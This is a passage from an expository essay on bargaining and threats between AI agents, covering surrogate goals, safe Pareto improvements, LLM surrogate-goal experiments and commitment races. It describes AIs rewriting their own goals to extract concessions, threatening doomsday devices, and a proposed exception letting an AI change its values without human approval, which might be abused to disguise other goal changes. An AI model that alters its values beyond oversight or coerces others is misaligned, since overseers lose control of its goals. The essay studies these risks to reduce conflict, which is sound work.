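In the essay's game of Chicken, two drivers each get −100 if neither swerves. A driver who never swerves gets 5 if the other swerves, and the fair payoff is 2. The threatener therefore does worse than if they had cooperated, as long as the other driver swerves with probability below $102/105$, or about 97 percent. If the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, the essay advises not giving in at all.

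The rule works less well if the demander can make another offer. The demander can ask for \$9, which the target accepts about half the time, and propose an even split whenever the target refuses. This earns the demander about \$7 on average. The target could ignore all later offers below its fair share, but it would then miss deals with people who have learned something new since their first offer.

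Agents that maximise expected utility also face a difficulty because, as with the coin toss between paperclips and staples, they can't strictly prefer a random choice to both of their options. Such an agent could instead draw a secret limit in advance and adopt a goal that forbids it to accept any larger demand. If the chance that the limit is at least $d$ dollars is just under $5/d$ for every $d$ above 5, the demander faces the same odds as before. The agent would have to prove that it had drawn the limit this way without revealing the limit.

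### Against a much stronger party

In the \$10 example, the demander gets nothing if the target refuses. A stronger demander might be able to take some of the money by force. If it demands \$6 and would have $W$ dollars after a fight, the formula gives these limits.

| What the stronger party gets by fighting | Highest chance of giving in to a demand for \$6 |
|---|---|
| \$0 | 83 percent |
| \$2 | 75 percent |
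| \$4 | 50 percent |
| \$5 | 0 |

So the target has to fight more often against a stronger opponent, and if the opponent can get more than \$5 by fighting, even certain refusal won't deter it. The target could instead decide that a stronger party's fair share is larger. If it treats \$7 as fair, it always accepts \$7 and rarely has to fight, but the stronger party then gets most of what it could have hoped to gain by threats. The rule doesn't specify what is fair, so the target still has to choose a baseline.

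The thought experiment about C is an extreme case. As before, C loses $h$ points for each paperclip, scores 100 if the alliance submits, and would use up 15 thumbtacks' worth of resources in a war.

| $h$ | C's score from peace | C's score from war | Highest chance of submission that deters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 15 | 53 percent |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 30 percent |
| 1 | 0 | −15 | 13 percent |
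| 1.5 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| 2 | −60 | −45 | None |

At $h = 2$, C prefers war to peace, so no policy of refusal can deter it.

If C had adopted its hatred only to make its threat believable, the alliance should use the row for $h = 0$ and give in just under 53 percent of the time. A thumbtack lover that foresaw this would average just under 60 if it changed its goal and made the threat, and 60 if it did neither, so it would have no reason to change. But if it has already changed, the alliance has to fight almost half the time.

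Another commenter on the essay objected that a threatener can reason the same way as its target. The target wants a policy that doesn't depend on what the threatener does, so that threateners learn to leave it alone, while the threatener wants to carry out its threats whatever the target's policy is, so that targets learn to give in. Each wants the other to adapt, which may lead to a race to commit first. The commenter thought that targets might have an advantage if they can cooperate with each other, but that threateners might have advantages too, possibly including strength, since a powerful threatener can survive more failed threats.

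### Surrogate goals

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes giving an agent a new goal for threats to target in place of its original ones. Suppose an agent wants money but wants even more to stay alive. It adds a goal to its utility function, to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants its money can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill it. If the agent refuses and the threatener makes the sphere, the agent has lost nothing it originally cared about.

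This surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, because the agent may still give in to prevent the sphere. Baumann wants it to give in as often as it would have to stay alive. To see why, suppose a threatener demands steel worth 10 paperclips from A. If A refuses, the threatener will destroy 50 of A's paperclips, using resources worth 5 paperclips to him. Suppose also that A gives in 80 percent of the time, and that making the sphere would take the same resources.

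| Threat | How often A gives in | Threatener's average gain | A's average loss in paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 50 paperclips | 80 percent | 7 | 18 |
| Make the sphere | 80 percent | 7 | 8 |
| Make the sphere | 70 percent | 5.5 | 7 |
| Make the sphere | 90 percent | 8.5 | 9 |

If A gave in to the sphere threat only 70 percent of the time, the threatener would go back to threatening paperclips, and A would again lose 18 on average. If A gave in 90 percent of the time, the threatener would prefer the sphere threat, but A would attract more extortion. At 80 percent, the threatener is indifferent between the two threats, so A should choose a substitute that takes the threatener slightly fewer resources to carry out. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, calls such a policy concession-equivalent in its 2026 research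 agenda.

Pretending to care about the sphere wouldn't work against a threatener who can see through it. The agent will refuse to pay to protect the sphere, so the threatener will threaten the agent's life instead. If the agent has really changed but the threatener doesn't believe it, he also threatens its life, and the agent responds as it would have before the change. A failed attempt at deflection therefore leaves the agent no worse off than if it hadn't tried.

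Baumann also considers how to keep the new goal from interfering with the old one. Platinum spheres of that size hardly ever occur, so the agent can normally ignore them. Alternatively, the new goal could take effect only when someone makes a threat, but then the agent has to distinguish threats from ordinary trade. This is as hard as it is for an agent that refuses blackmail.

The surrogate goal should also be separate from the original goal. An agent that wants to survive shouldn't choose "prevent murder" as its surrogate, because a threat to kill it would target both goals. Even if the goals are separate, a threatener might threaten to kill the agent as well as create the sphere, to apply more pressure. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate with no upper limit on how bad the threatened outcome can be, such as a sphere that becomes worse as it gets larger, so that a threatener can make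 a stronger threat without involving the original goal.

He warns against making threats less profitable than before, since threateners might then punish the agent for adopting the surrogate goal by targeting its original one. But keeping threats exactly as profitable as before is hard to do for long. Cheaper platinum mining, for example, would make the sphere threat more attractive.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when several agents share the original goal. If a family wants one member to survive and each relative adopts a different surrogate, a threatener may still prefer threatening to kill that member, because this puts pressure on all the relatives at once. Baumann suggests that agents would need a common scheme that gives similar surrogates to agents with similar goals. He doesn't know how they would agree on one, and some might gain by departing from it.

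Once the agent has adopted the surrogate goal, threats to make spheres trouble it. It might then want to add a second surrogate to protect the first, or delete its dislike of spheres. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its new utility function. One reader proposed making the surrogate goal the prevention of an event that sometimes happens naturally and takes few resources to prevent. The agent would then have a reason to keep the goal even when nobody was threatening it. However, any resources it used to prevent natural occurrences would be wasted from the standpoint of its original goal.

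### Green paperclips

A surrogate can also be something that the original goal favours. Suppose an agent that wants more paperclips expects to meet enemies that want to hurt it. It publicly changes its utility function so that green paperclips cause it great harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips, which gives the agent more of what it originally wanted.

For example, suppose the new function gives 1 point to an ordinary paperclip and −10 to a green one. An enemy can either destroy 100 ordinary paperclips or make 20 green ones. The first would lower the agent's score by 100 and the second by 200, so an enemy trying to do the most harm makes the green ones. By the original goal, the agent gains 20 paperclips instead of losing 100.

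The agent can easily avoid making green paperclips itself by using other colours. But it will also want to stop its enemies from making them and to destroy any it finds, which are both losses under the original goal. The plan also works only if enemies care solely about the agent's current goal. An enemy that knew the agent's history and wanted to frustrate its original goal would keep destroying paperclips. Baumann considers a similar way of turning threats into good outcomes and finds it particularly brittle.

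### Improvements that are safe for everyone

The sphere example leaves the threatener no worse off and the target better off, whatever either would have demanded or conceded. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a general theory of such changes. Each player hands a game to a trusted representative, whom they would normally tell to play as well as possible. The players could instead agree to rule out some strategies and have the representatives value the outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave no player worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

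In Oesterheld and Conitzer's opening example, two countries want the same desert, where geologists have found oil, and they will go to war if neither backs down. If each is confident that the other will back down, no fixed division will satisfy both. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because the players don't have to agree on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a small game in which Row can Dare or Swerve, and Column can Dare, Swerve or Concede.

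| | Column Dares | Column Swerves | Column Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row Dares | Row −9, Column −9 | Row 5, Column 1 | Row 8, Column 0 |
| Row Swerves | Row 1, Column 5 | Row 3, Column 3 | Row 8, Column 0 |

Column always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it never concedes. In the remaining game, each player might hope to get 5 by daring while the other swerves. They could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 3, but neither will accept this if both expect 5.

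The players can instead commit to playing a substitute game with tokens labelled Dare and Swerve, and then acting on the result.

| | Column's token is Dare | Column's token is Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Row's token is Dare | Row −2, Column −2 | Row 5, Column 3 |
| Row's token is Swerve | Row 3, Column 5 | Row 4, Column 4 |

If Row's token is Dare and Column's is Swerve, Column concedes in the real game, which gives Row 8. Row then pays Column 3, so Row ends up with 5 and Column with 3. If both tokens are Dare, the players use a random device that makes both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, which gives each an average of −2. Payments from Row also produce the other two results.

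Every payoff in the substitute game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change what an expected utility maximiser prefers, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. For example, if each would have dared one time in six, each still does, and their average payoff rises from about 2.67 to about 3.83. A player who was certain of getting 5 still gets 5, and nobody does worse than before.

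The argument assumes that players choose the same way when only the scale of the payoffs changes. That is reasonable for ideal maximisers, but people, or AI systems trained on human behaviour, might take more risks when they would lose 2 in a collision than when they would lose 9.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how to save the value that conflict would destroy. In another version of Chicken, the two payoffs total −18 if both players dare and 6 otherwise. The players promise always to play an outcome worth 6 in total. They also sell a security beforehand and pay its holder 24 if both tokens are Dare. That payment leaves each player with −9, as in a real collision. A bettor who thinks each will dare one time in six values the security at 24/36, or about 0.67. The players share the sale price whatever happens, and their incentives in the token game stay the same.

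In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, token games with payments made safe Pareto improvements larger and much more frequent than earlier methods did. But allowing payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because players can use them to shift gains from one to the other. The players therefore still have to bargain at a later stage, although with less at stake if they fail to agree.

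### When would each agent accept one?

A change that would benefit everyone if all agents adopted it may not appeal to each agent individually. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study this problem for agents that submit programs that can read each other. The programs make their usual demands and, if those demands conflict, try to settle on a less destructive outcome.

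The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, both try to take over without using the device, which is still a conflict but a less terrible one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues find conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and under which none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. The conditions are strict. The agents must commit simultaneously, be able to check how the others' programs would have responded to different programs, and not expect others to bargain harder against agents that renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to examine whether agents can do without these assumptions.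 In unpublished work, it found that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitment.

An agent may demand more when it knows that failure will do less harm, much as insured drivers may take more risks. Its counterpart would then be wise to refuse the arrangement. The agenda distinguishes two ways of ruling this out. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would refuse. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent knowing in advance that its counterpart would refuse.

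Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the argument. A safe Pareto improvement may be better than the players' default strategies without being better than every other strategy they could adopt. A player might prefer a tougher policy of its own to both the default and the improvement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people. This would be risky if the AI could pass off other goal changes as surrogate goals.

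### Giving language models a surrogate goal

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report the first experiments on whether surrogate goals work in practice. They wanted language models to treat someone's threat to burn his own money like an equally expensive threat to harm the user.

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which people then checked twice and mostly had to correct. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas.

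Some models tended to refuse every threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore added instructions about which threats to take seriously, so that the models' responses varied sensibly. They then compared four methods of implementing a surrogate goal.

- A single prompt explains surrogate goals and gives examples of different kinds of threat.
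- Fine-tuning trains GPT-3.5 to respond to threats of burning money as it would to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a text contains a threat to burn money, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step takes place in a separate context.
- A refined version of the three-step procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

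The separate contexts matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that nobody will get hurt. In the last step, the context contains only an ordinary threat, so the model has no such reason to refuse.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared its original response to the ordinary threat with its new response to the surrogate one. If the two rates are $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$, each from $n$ samples, the estimated squared difference is

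$$(\bar X - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{s_X^2}{n} - \frac{s_Y^2}{n}$$

where $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the sample variances. The subtraction corrects for differences that arise by chance, and can make an estimate slightly negative. A true average of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points in how often the model gives in.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step procedure a close second. The single prompt did much worse, and the ranking was the same across the models tested. Because GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, the three-step procedure produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own earlier responses than from those of the stronger GPT-4.

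A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure both barely changed responses to ordinary threats and did well on pointless ones. The single prompt did poorly on ordinary threats and inconsistently on pointless ones. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody was making a threat but a model could prevent money from burning, for example when a bush fire was approaching a house full of cash.

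| Method | Match with original responses to threats | Approximate change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, model reasons first | Poor | Slightly over 5 percentage points |
| Single prompt, immediate answer | Poor | Over 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The single prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mainly because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores. On a test of truthfulness, only the single prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. No method greatly changed the models' agreement with statements about values and personality, but the single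 prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often.

The three-step procedure looks like the best of the four because it leaves ordinary behaviour nearly intact. However, the researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, and current models might follow a single prompt much more reliably.

The larger limitation is that nobody in the experiments chose which threat to make. The results suggest that a model can keep its concessions roughly unchanged, but they don't show that a real threatener would trust it enough to switch to burning money. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

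### Would a surrogate goal have saved A?

A surrogate goal would not have helped A in the original thought experiment, because A and B submitted to the threat. Surrogate goals limit the damage when a target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. With a perfect surrogate, A and B would have submitted just as readily to prevent a platinum sphere, and A would still have ended up with no paperclips.

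Suppose the alliance has protective clauses and refuses to give in. A surrogate could then help against a thumbtack lover that threatens war only for gain. If it made a sphere instead of fighting, A would keep 60 paperclips rather than 30. But C hates paperclips for their own sake. At $h = 2$, it scores −45 from war, while making a sphere and leaving the alliance alone would score −60 or less. C would prefer war however few resources a sphere took, because it wants to destroy the paperclips. A also cannot find a substitute that is separate from its original goal and that C would enjoy as much as the war. Green paperclips would not work either, since C would hate making them.

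A and B might do better to copy the result of a war without fighting one. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this simulated conflict. In the invented figures, a real war leaves 30 paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. The alliance could agree to make only 30 paperclips, and C could agree to leave the thumbtacks alone.

| C's dislike of paperclips | C's score from peace | From real war | From simulated war |
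|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 2$ | −60 | −45 | 0 |
| $h = 1$ | 0 | −15 | 30 |

At $h = 2$, C would have attacked anyway. Simulating the war is better for C and lets B keep 60 thumbtacks instead of 30, while A gets 30 paperclips either way. At $h = 1$, C would not have fought a real war, but it gains from starting a simulated one, and A would lose half its paperclips. A should therefore accept a simulated war only if C would otherwise have fought a real one. To judge that, A has to know how much C hates paperclips, and C has reason to exaggerate its hatred or to increase it by changing its own goal.

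## When every agent can rewrite its goals

C could gain by hating paperclips more than it does now, and A and B could similarly gain by becoming harder to satisfy. For example, the agent that can't bear less than \$80 out of \$100 gets its \$80 from any ordinary agent, which would rather have \$20 than nothing. But if both agents have made this change, no split satisfies them, and both get nothing.

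### Choosing whether to be stubborn

Suppose that each agent decides before they meet whether to adopt the stubborn goal, and that two ordinary agents would split the money evenly. Each judges the decision by its original goal, which counts only dollars.

| | The other stays ordinary | The other becomes stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Stay ordinary | \$50 | \$20 |
| Become stubborn | \$80 | \$0 |

Each agent wants to be stubborn if the other is ordinary, and ordinary if the other is stubborn. The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one of them is stubborn, but nothing in the game determines which one. It also has an equilibrium in which both randomise. If the other agent is stubborn with probability $t$, the two choices are equally good when

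$$80(1-t) = 50(1-t) + 20t$$

which gives $t = 0.6$. Both agents are then stubborn 36 percent of the time, and each averages \$32. They would get \$50 each if neither could change its goal.

For a stubborn agent that insists on $d$ dollars, with $d$ above 50, the same calculation gives $t = (d-50)/50$. Stubborn agents are more common in equilibrium when they demand more, because they then get more from an ordinary agent and leave it less.

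| Stubborn demand | Chance that each is stubborn | Chance of no deal | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$60 | 20 percent | 4 percent | \$48 |
| \$80 | 60 percent | 36 percent | \$32 |
| \$90 | 80 percent | 64 percent | \$18 |

An agent could instead adopt a goal that refuses any share below \$50. It gets \$50 from ordinary agents and from others like itself. It gets nothing from a stubborn agent, whereas an ordinary agent would get \$20, so refusing never earns the refuser more in a given encounter. But refusing makes stubbornness less profitable, which also protects the ordinary agents who would have given in. If a share $f$ of agents refuse and the rest are ordinary, a newly stubborn agent averages $80(1-f)$ dollars, which is less than the \$50 it would get by staying ordinary once $f$ is above 37.5 percent.

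Evolution seems to favour the even split, though not always. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) describes a game in which two players each demand 3, 5 or 7 out of 10. Populations are more likely to evolve the demand for 5 than the unequal demands. But if incompatible demands leave both players with nothing, a population can also settle into a mixture where three sevenths demand 3 and the rest demand 7. Everyone then averages 3, while a newcomer who demands 5 averages only about 2.1.

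People also clash less than we might expect from theory. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena play 16 rounds of an ultimatum game for 12 euros, with a new partner each round. A rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing.

In one of the three versions, both players could first commit simultaneously to a minimum share. The proposer gains nothing by committing, since it does at least as well by waiting and offering exactly the responder's minimum. A selfish responder should therefore commit to 10 euros, but none did. Most commitments were close to the even split of 6 euros each. In the late rounds the players wasted almost nothing, less than in the version without commitments.

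Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit these results best. A paperclip agent has neither motive, so the experiment is better evidence about people (and perhaps AI systems trained on human writing) than about agents with simple fixed goals.

### Racing to commit

If B sees A become stubborn before B has chosen, B's best response is to stay ordinary and take \$20. Each agent therefore wants to go first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this could trap agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reputation at stake.

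Agent A wins the race to commit if agent B's choice of goal depends on A's and not the other way round, even if A acts later. For example, B might foresee on Monday that A will commit on Tuesday, and choose its own goal to suit. An agent wins by committing before it learns much about the other side, which means committing before thinking very hard.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then change themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

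The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose two agents divide \$100, but one of them can't use more than \$60. Nash's solution still gives each \$50. The rival standard divides the money in proportion to the most each could have hoped for, \$100 and \$60, so they get \$62.50 and \$37.50. If each agent has bound itself to the standard that favours it, they demand \$112.50 between them, and each sincerely believes it is resisting an unfair demand.

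Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may commit before they are wise enough. They would all gain if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. Software agents can also make drastic commitments easily. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't edit herself to make sure she followed through.

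### Can a sound reasoner ignore the head start?

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when someone else appears committed. His rule is to accept unfair demands only some of the time, so an agent following it would accept the demand for \$80 with a probability just below 5/8, no matter when the demander committed. The demander would then average less than \$50 and gain nothing by committing first. He was especially suspicious of any theory in which the agent that thinks less does better.

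Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well, but wasn't confident that the AIs people build will be like that. Developers might give an AI one of the standard decision theories, which would make it give in to whoever committed first. Or the AI might pick up such a theory early and make binding commitments before it learned better.

Wei Dai wasn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He thought it was also plausible that everyone would just try to win the races as cleverly as they could, with some trading and cooperation.

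Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a general answer is hard because refusal deters only those who take it into account. Some agents will have committed to their demands without considering refusal, for fear that compromise would weaken their position. Against such an agent, Yudkowsky's rule yields \$12.50 on average, while giving in would yield \$20.

Suppose every opponent would demand \$80 from an agent known to give in. With the rule, a share $u$ of them demand it anyway and the rest settle for an even split. The rule is better if

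$$12.5u + 50(1-u) > 20$$

which holds as long as $u$ is below 80 percent. So in this game the rule does well even if most opponents ignore it. Dai's doubt concerns situations where it isn't clear what a fair share is, or who is threatening whom.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. An agent only has to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, and it can put off learning that indefinitely. If both agents do this, their claims may overlap slightly, so the essay suggests penalties that grow with the overlap. If the other side takes more than an agent's claim leaves for it, the agent destroys the excess, plus another half point for every point by which the agent's own share falls short of its claim.

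If both claim 51 percent of a pie, each ends up with 47. The overlap is 2 points and the penalties destroy 6, or three points for each point of overlap. At this rate, nothing is left once both sides claim two thirds. The rule therefore limits the damage from small misjudgements but does nothing for two agents that both want 80 percent. The additional half point discourages gambling. Without it, an agent could safely claim 70 percent in case the other wanted only 30, because if the other wanted more, the agent would still get whatever the other had left for it.

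A few days later, the essay's writer pointed out a possibly fatal flaw. An agent would gain by making an exception for opponents that had committed to a harsh ultimatum without foreseeing the exception. Giving in to them gets the agent something, and the exception can't have encouraged their ultimatum. But if many agents make this exception, opponents again benefit from committing early and thoughtlessly.

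### Commitments that leave room to think

These arguments mostly treat commitment as all or nothing. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) allows for partial commitment. Two agents first go through a preparation period, in which each can restrict the program that will later bargain for it, find out what restrictions the other has accepted, or work on better ways to commit. Bargaining starts once each knows which single program the other has settled on. The programs then make demands and state what they will do if those demands conflict.

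One program in the model demands everything if it can prove that the program it meets would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. It would take all \$100 from an ordinary agent that accepts anything above nothing. Two copies of it could split the money evenly, which two agents with the 80 percent goal can never do, but it would still fight an agent with that goal.

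An agent can also make a partial commitment. It might hand its later bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal, or write strong norms of impartiality into a document that others can audit. The two AIs with different fairness standards could each commit early to resisting bullies, but wait to define bullying until they had met and heard each other's reasons. This would protect them from most exploitation without committing them to a war over \$12.50.

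An agent that isn't ready to commit can instead stop listening to its rival. If it can't learn of a harsh demand, the rival has less reason to commit to one. But the rival may stop listening too, and the two may then discover that their commitments are incompatible when it is too late to change them.

Agents in the model need not commit at the same moment, and their choices need not be in equilibrium, so clashes remain possible and safe Pareto improvements would still help limit the harm. Every commitment is fully credible, and agents meet only two at a time. Reputation therefore plays no direct part in the model, although it is the main restraint on Kokotajlo's bullies in ordinary life.

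### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether selfish agents can learn to use commitments without being told what to promise. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, the agents all act independently. The payoffs themselves don't change.

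The agents learn by trial and error what to propose, when to commit and how to act without an agreement. When adjusting its proposals, each agent takes into account how they affect the others' willingness to commit. In some versions, training also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement.

In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect when they had no agreement. Agents that learned independently soon ended up defecting, and so did agents that could offer each other payments. A mediator trained to raise the total payoff did second best.

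In a longer game, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of squares. At each step, an agent gained 1 point for every square it had advanced and lost 2 for every square the other had advanced. Only the agents that could commit learned to stay back.

Another game was harder because no agreement about a single round could help both players. If one gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 2, and otherwise both get nothing. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each a net gain of 1 every two rounds.

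The method also worked with up to ten agents in a game where each is tempted to let the others contribute to a shared benefit without contributing itself. With the added training penalty, the agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99 percent of the time. They also weren't easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner always proposed to defect rejected the plan and defected too.

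This is good evidence that selfish learners can discover mutually useful promises. We can learn little from it about commitment races, because no agent could commit on its own to a demand or a threat, and the environment enforced every agreement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which language models negotiate in conversation over which tiles they will cover for each other. In one variant, the conversation serves as the contract, to test whether vague wording makes enforcement fail.

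Giving every agent a veto may be riskier when agents can also commit alone. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any share below some minimum. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough, probably because the others can leave out a member who demands too much.

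### When competition consumes the original goal

The paper that introduced Alice takes the case of many agents to an extreme. It defines a hyper-competitive environment by four conditions:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- Every AI has access to the same technology.
- The AIs don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

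Suppose that each day every agent plays a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma with another agent chosen at random. The only reliable way to cooperate is to show in one's utility function an intention to cooperate if the other agent has the same intention. Let $p$ be the share of an agent's utility function devoted to influencing others in this way, which leaves $1-p$ for everything else it wants. The paper assumes that agents with a higher $p$ get more resources.

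If everyone has $p = 0.5$, an agent that moves to 0.51 gets slightly more than its neighbours. Since even a slight disadvantage is fatal, the others have to raise $p$ too to survive. The same happens at 0.51 and at every higher level, so $p$ tends to 1.

In a story used to teach this logic, Lord Voldemort offers to free 70 percent of a starving city's people from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. If the survivors could expect a life much better than death, some of the other 30 percent would have mutilated themselves more to take their places. Competition therefore continues until surviving is barely better than dying. Economists similarly argue that the profits of firms in perfect competition fall to zero in the long run.

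By its original goal, a paperclip agent is right to go along with this. If it keeps $p$ low, it dies and makes no paperclips, whereas with $p = 0.99$ it can still give them some weight. Even a small weight could mean an enormous number of paperclips if the agent controls enough of the universe. A protective clause would therefore permit every step, though it should stop the agent from giving up paperclips altogether.

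The argument depends heavily on the assumption that more weight always brings more resources. The paper supports this by comparing an ally who devotes 50 percent of their utility function to not betraying friends with one who devotes 51 percent. Anyone would prefer the second, other things being equal. But Alice only needed a penalty of slightly more than 3 paperclips to trust the agent, and a penalty of 30 would not have made her treat it any better. If 50 percent is already enough to rule out betrayal, the extra percentage point adds nothing. The pressure on $p$ continues only if temptations keep growing, or if agents compete on how much they give their partners as well as on reliability.

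The paper also lists its own exceptions. The agents could agree on a maximum for $p$, just as the starving citizens could agree to limit the cutting. Such an agreement is partly self-policing, because an agent can influence others by raising its $p$ only if they see the change. But the agent might show the change to one neighbour and hide it from everyone else.

If a single utility function is best for gathering resources, all the survivors will end up with it. But there may be no single best function. One might do best near a black hole and another in the empty space between galaxies. The best function can also depend on which functions other agents have. In the \$100 game, for example, if agents meet at random and those that earn more become more common, the population settles at 60 percent stubborn and 40 percent ordinary.

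Agents could still conflict even if their goals converged completely. Two agents that both want paperclips to exist can work together, but two agents that each want to survive at the other's expense are in conflict, although their goals have the same form.

### When agents choose their partners

The pairs in the hyper-competitive example form at random. If agents can pick their partners, competition to look attractive might push $p$ up even faster. In *Why cooperation is not running away*, Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019) found that, in living things, this depends on how choosy individuals are.

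Suppose an agent that cooperates at level $x$ gives its partner $4x$ and uses up $x^2$ of its own resources. Two partners at the same level then each get $4x - x^2$.

| Level of cooperation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each partner | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Level 2 is best for both agents. But everyone would like a partner at level 3, so agents may compete to be chosen by offering higher levels. Geoffroy and colleagues found that if agents can change partners without losing anything, cooperation rises until it leaves no net benefit, which here happens at level 4. Letting $p$ tend to 1 gives the same result.

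The escalation stops if agents can adjust their standards to their own level of cooperation. An agent at level 3 will then hold out for a partner at level 3, because it would lose 1 by pairing with one at level 2. So agents at level 3 pair with each other and get 3 each, while partners at level 2 get 4 each. When agents lose almost nothing by changing partners, cooperation settles at the level that is best for everyone. This looks like the more relevant case, because an agent that can rewrite its utility function can presumably rewrite its standards too.

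A Peer Community In recommendation of the study adds two other limits on the search for a better partner. An individual may die while searching, and the most cooperative individuals are usually taken, so the available partners are less cooperative than average.

The freedom to leave can also make cooperation shallower. According to *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, individuals that can easily replace a partner have less reason to protect the one they have. They help when others are watching but may leave when the partner really needs them. Agents that can fully read each other's goals would notice this lack of commitment, but agents with only a partial view might reward a partner that only appears loyal.

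Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, ask which preferences do best when agents choose both whom to deal with and how to behave. Purely selfish agents can fail because they may be unable to cooperate even with each other. Agents that care only about a pair's total payoff can also fail, because they accept a bad share of it.

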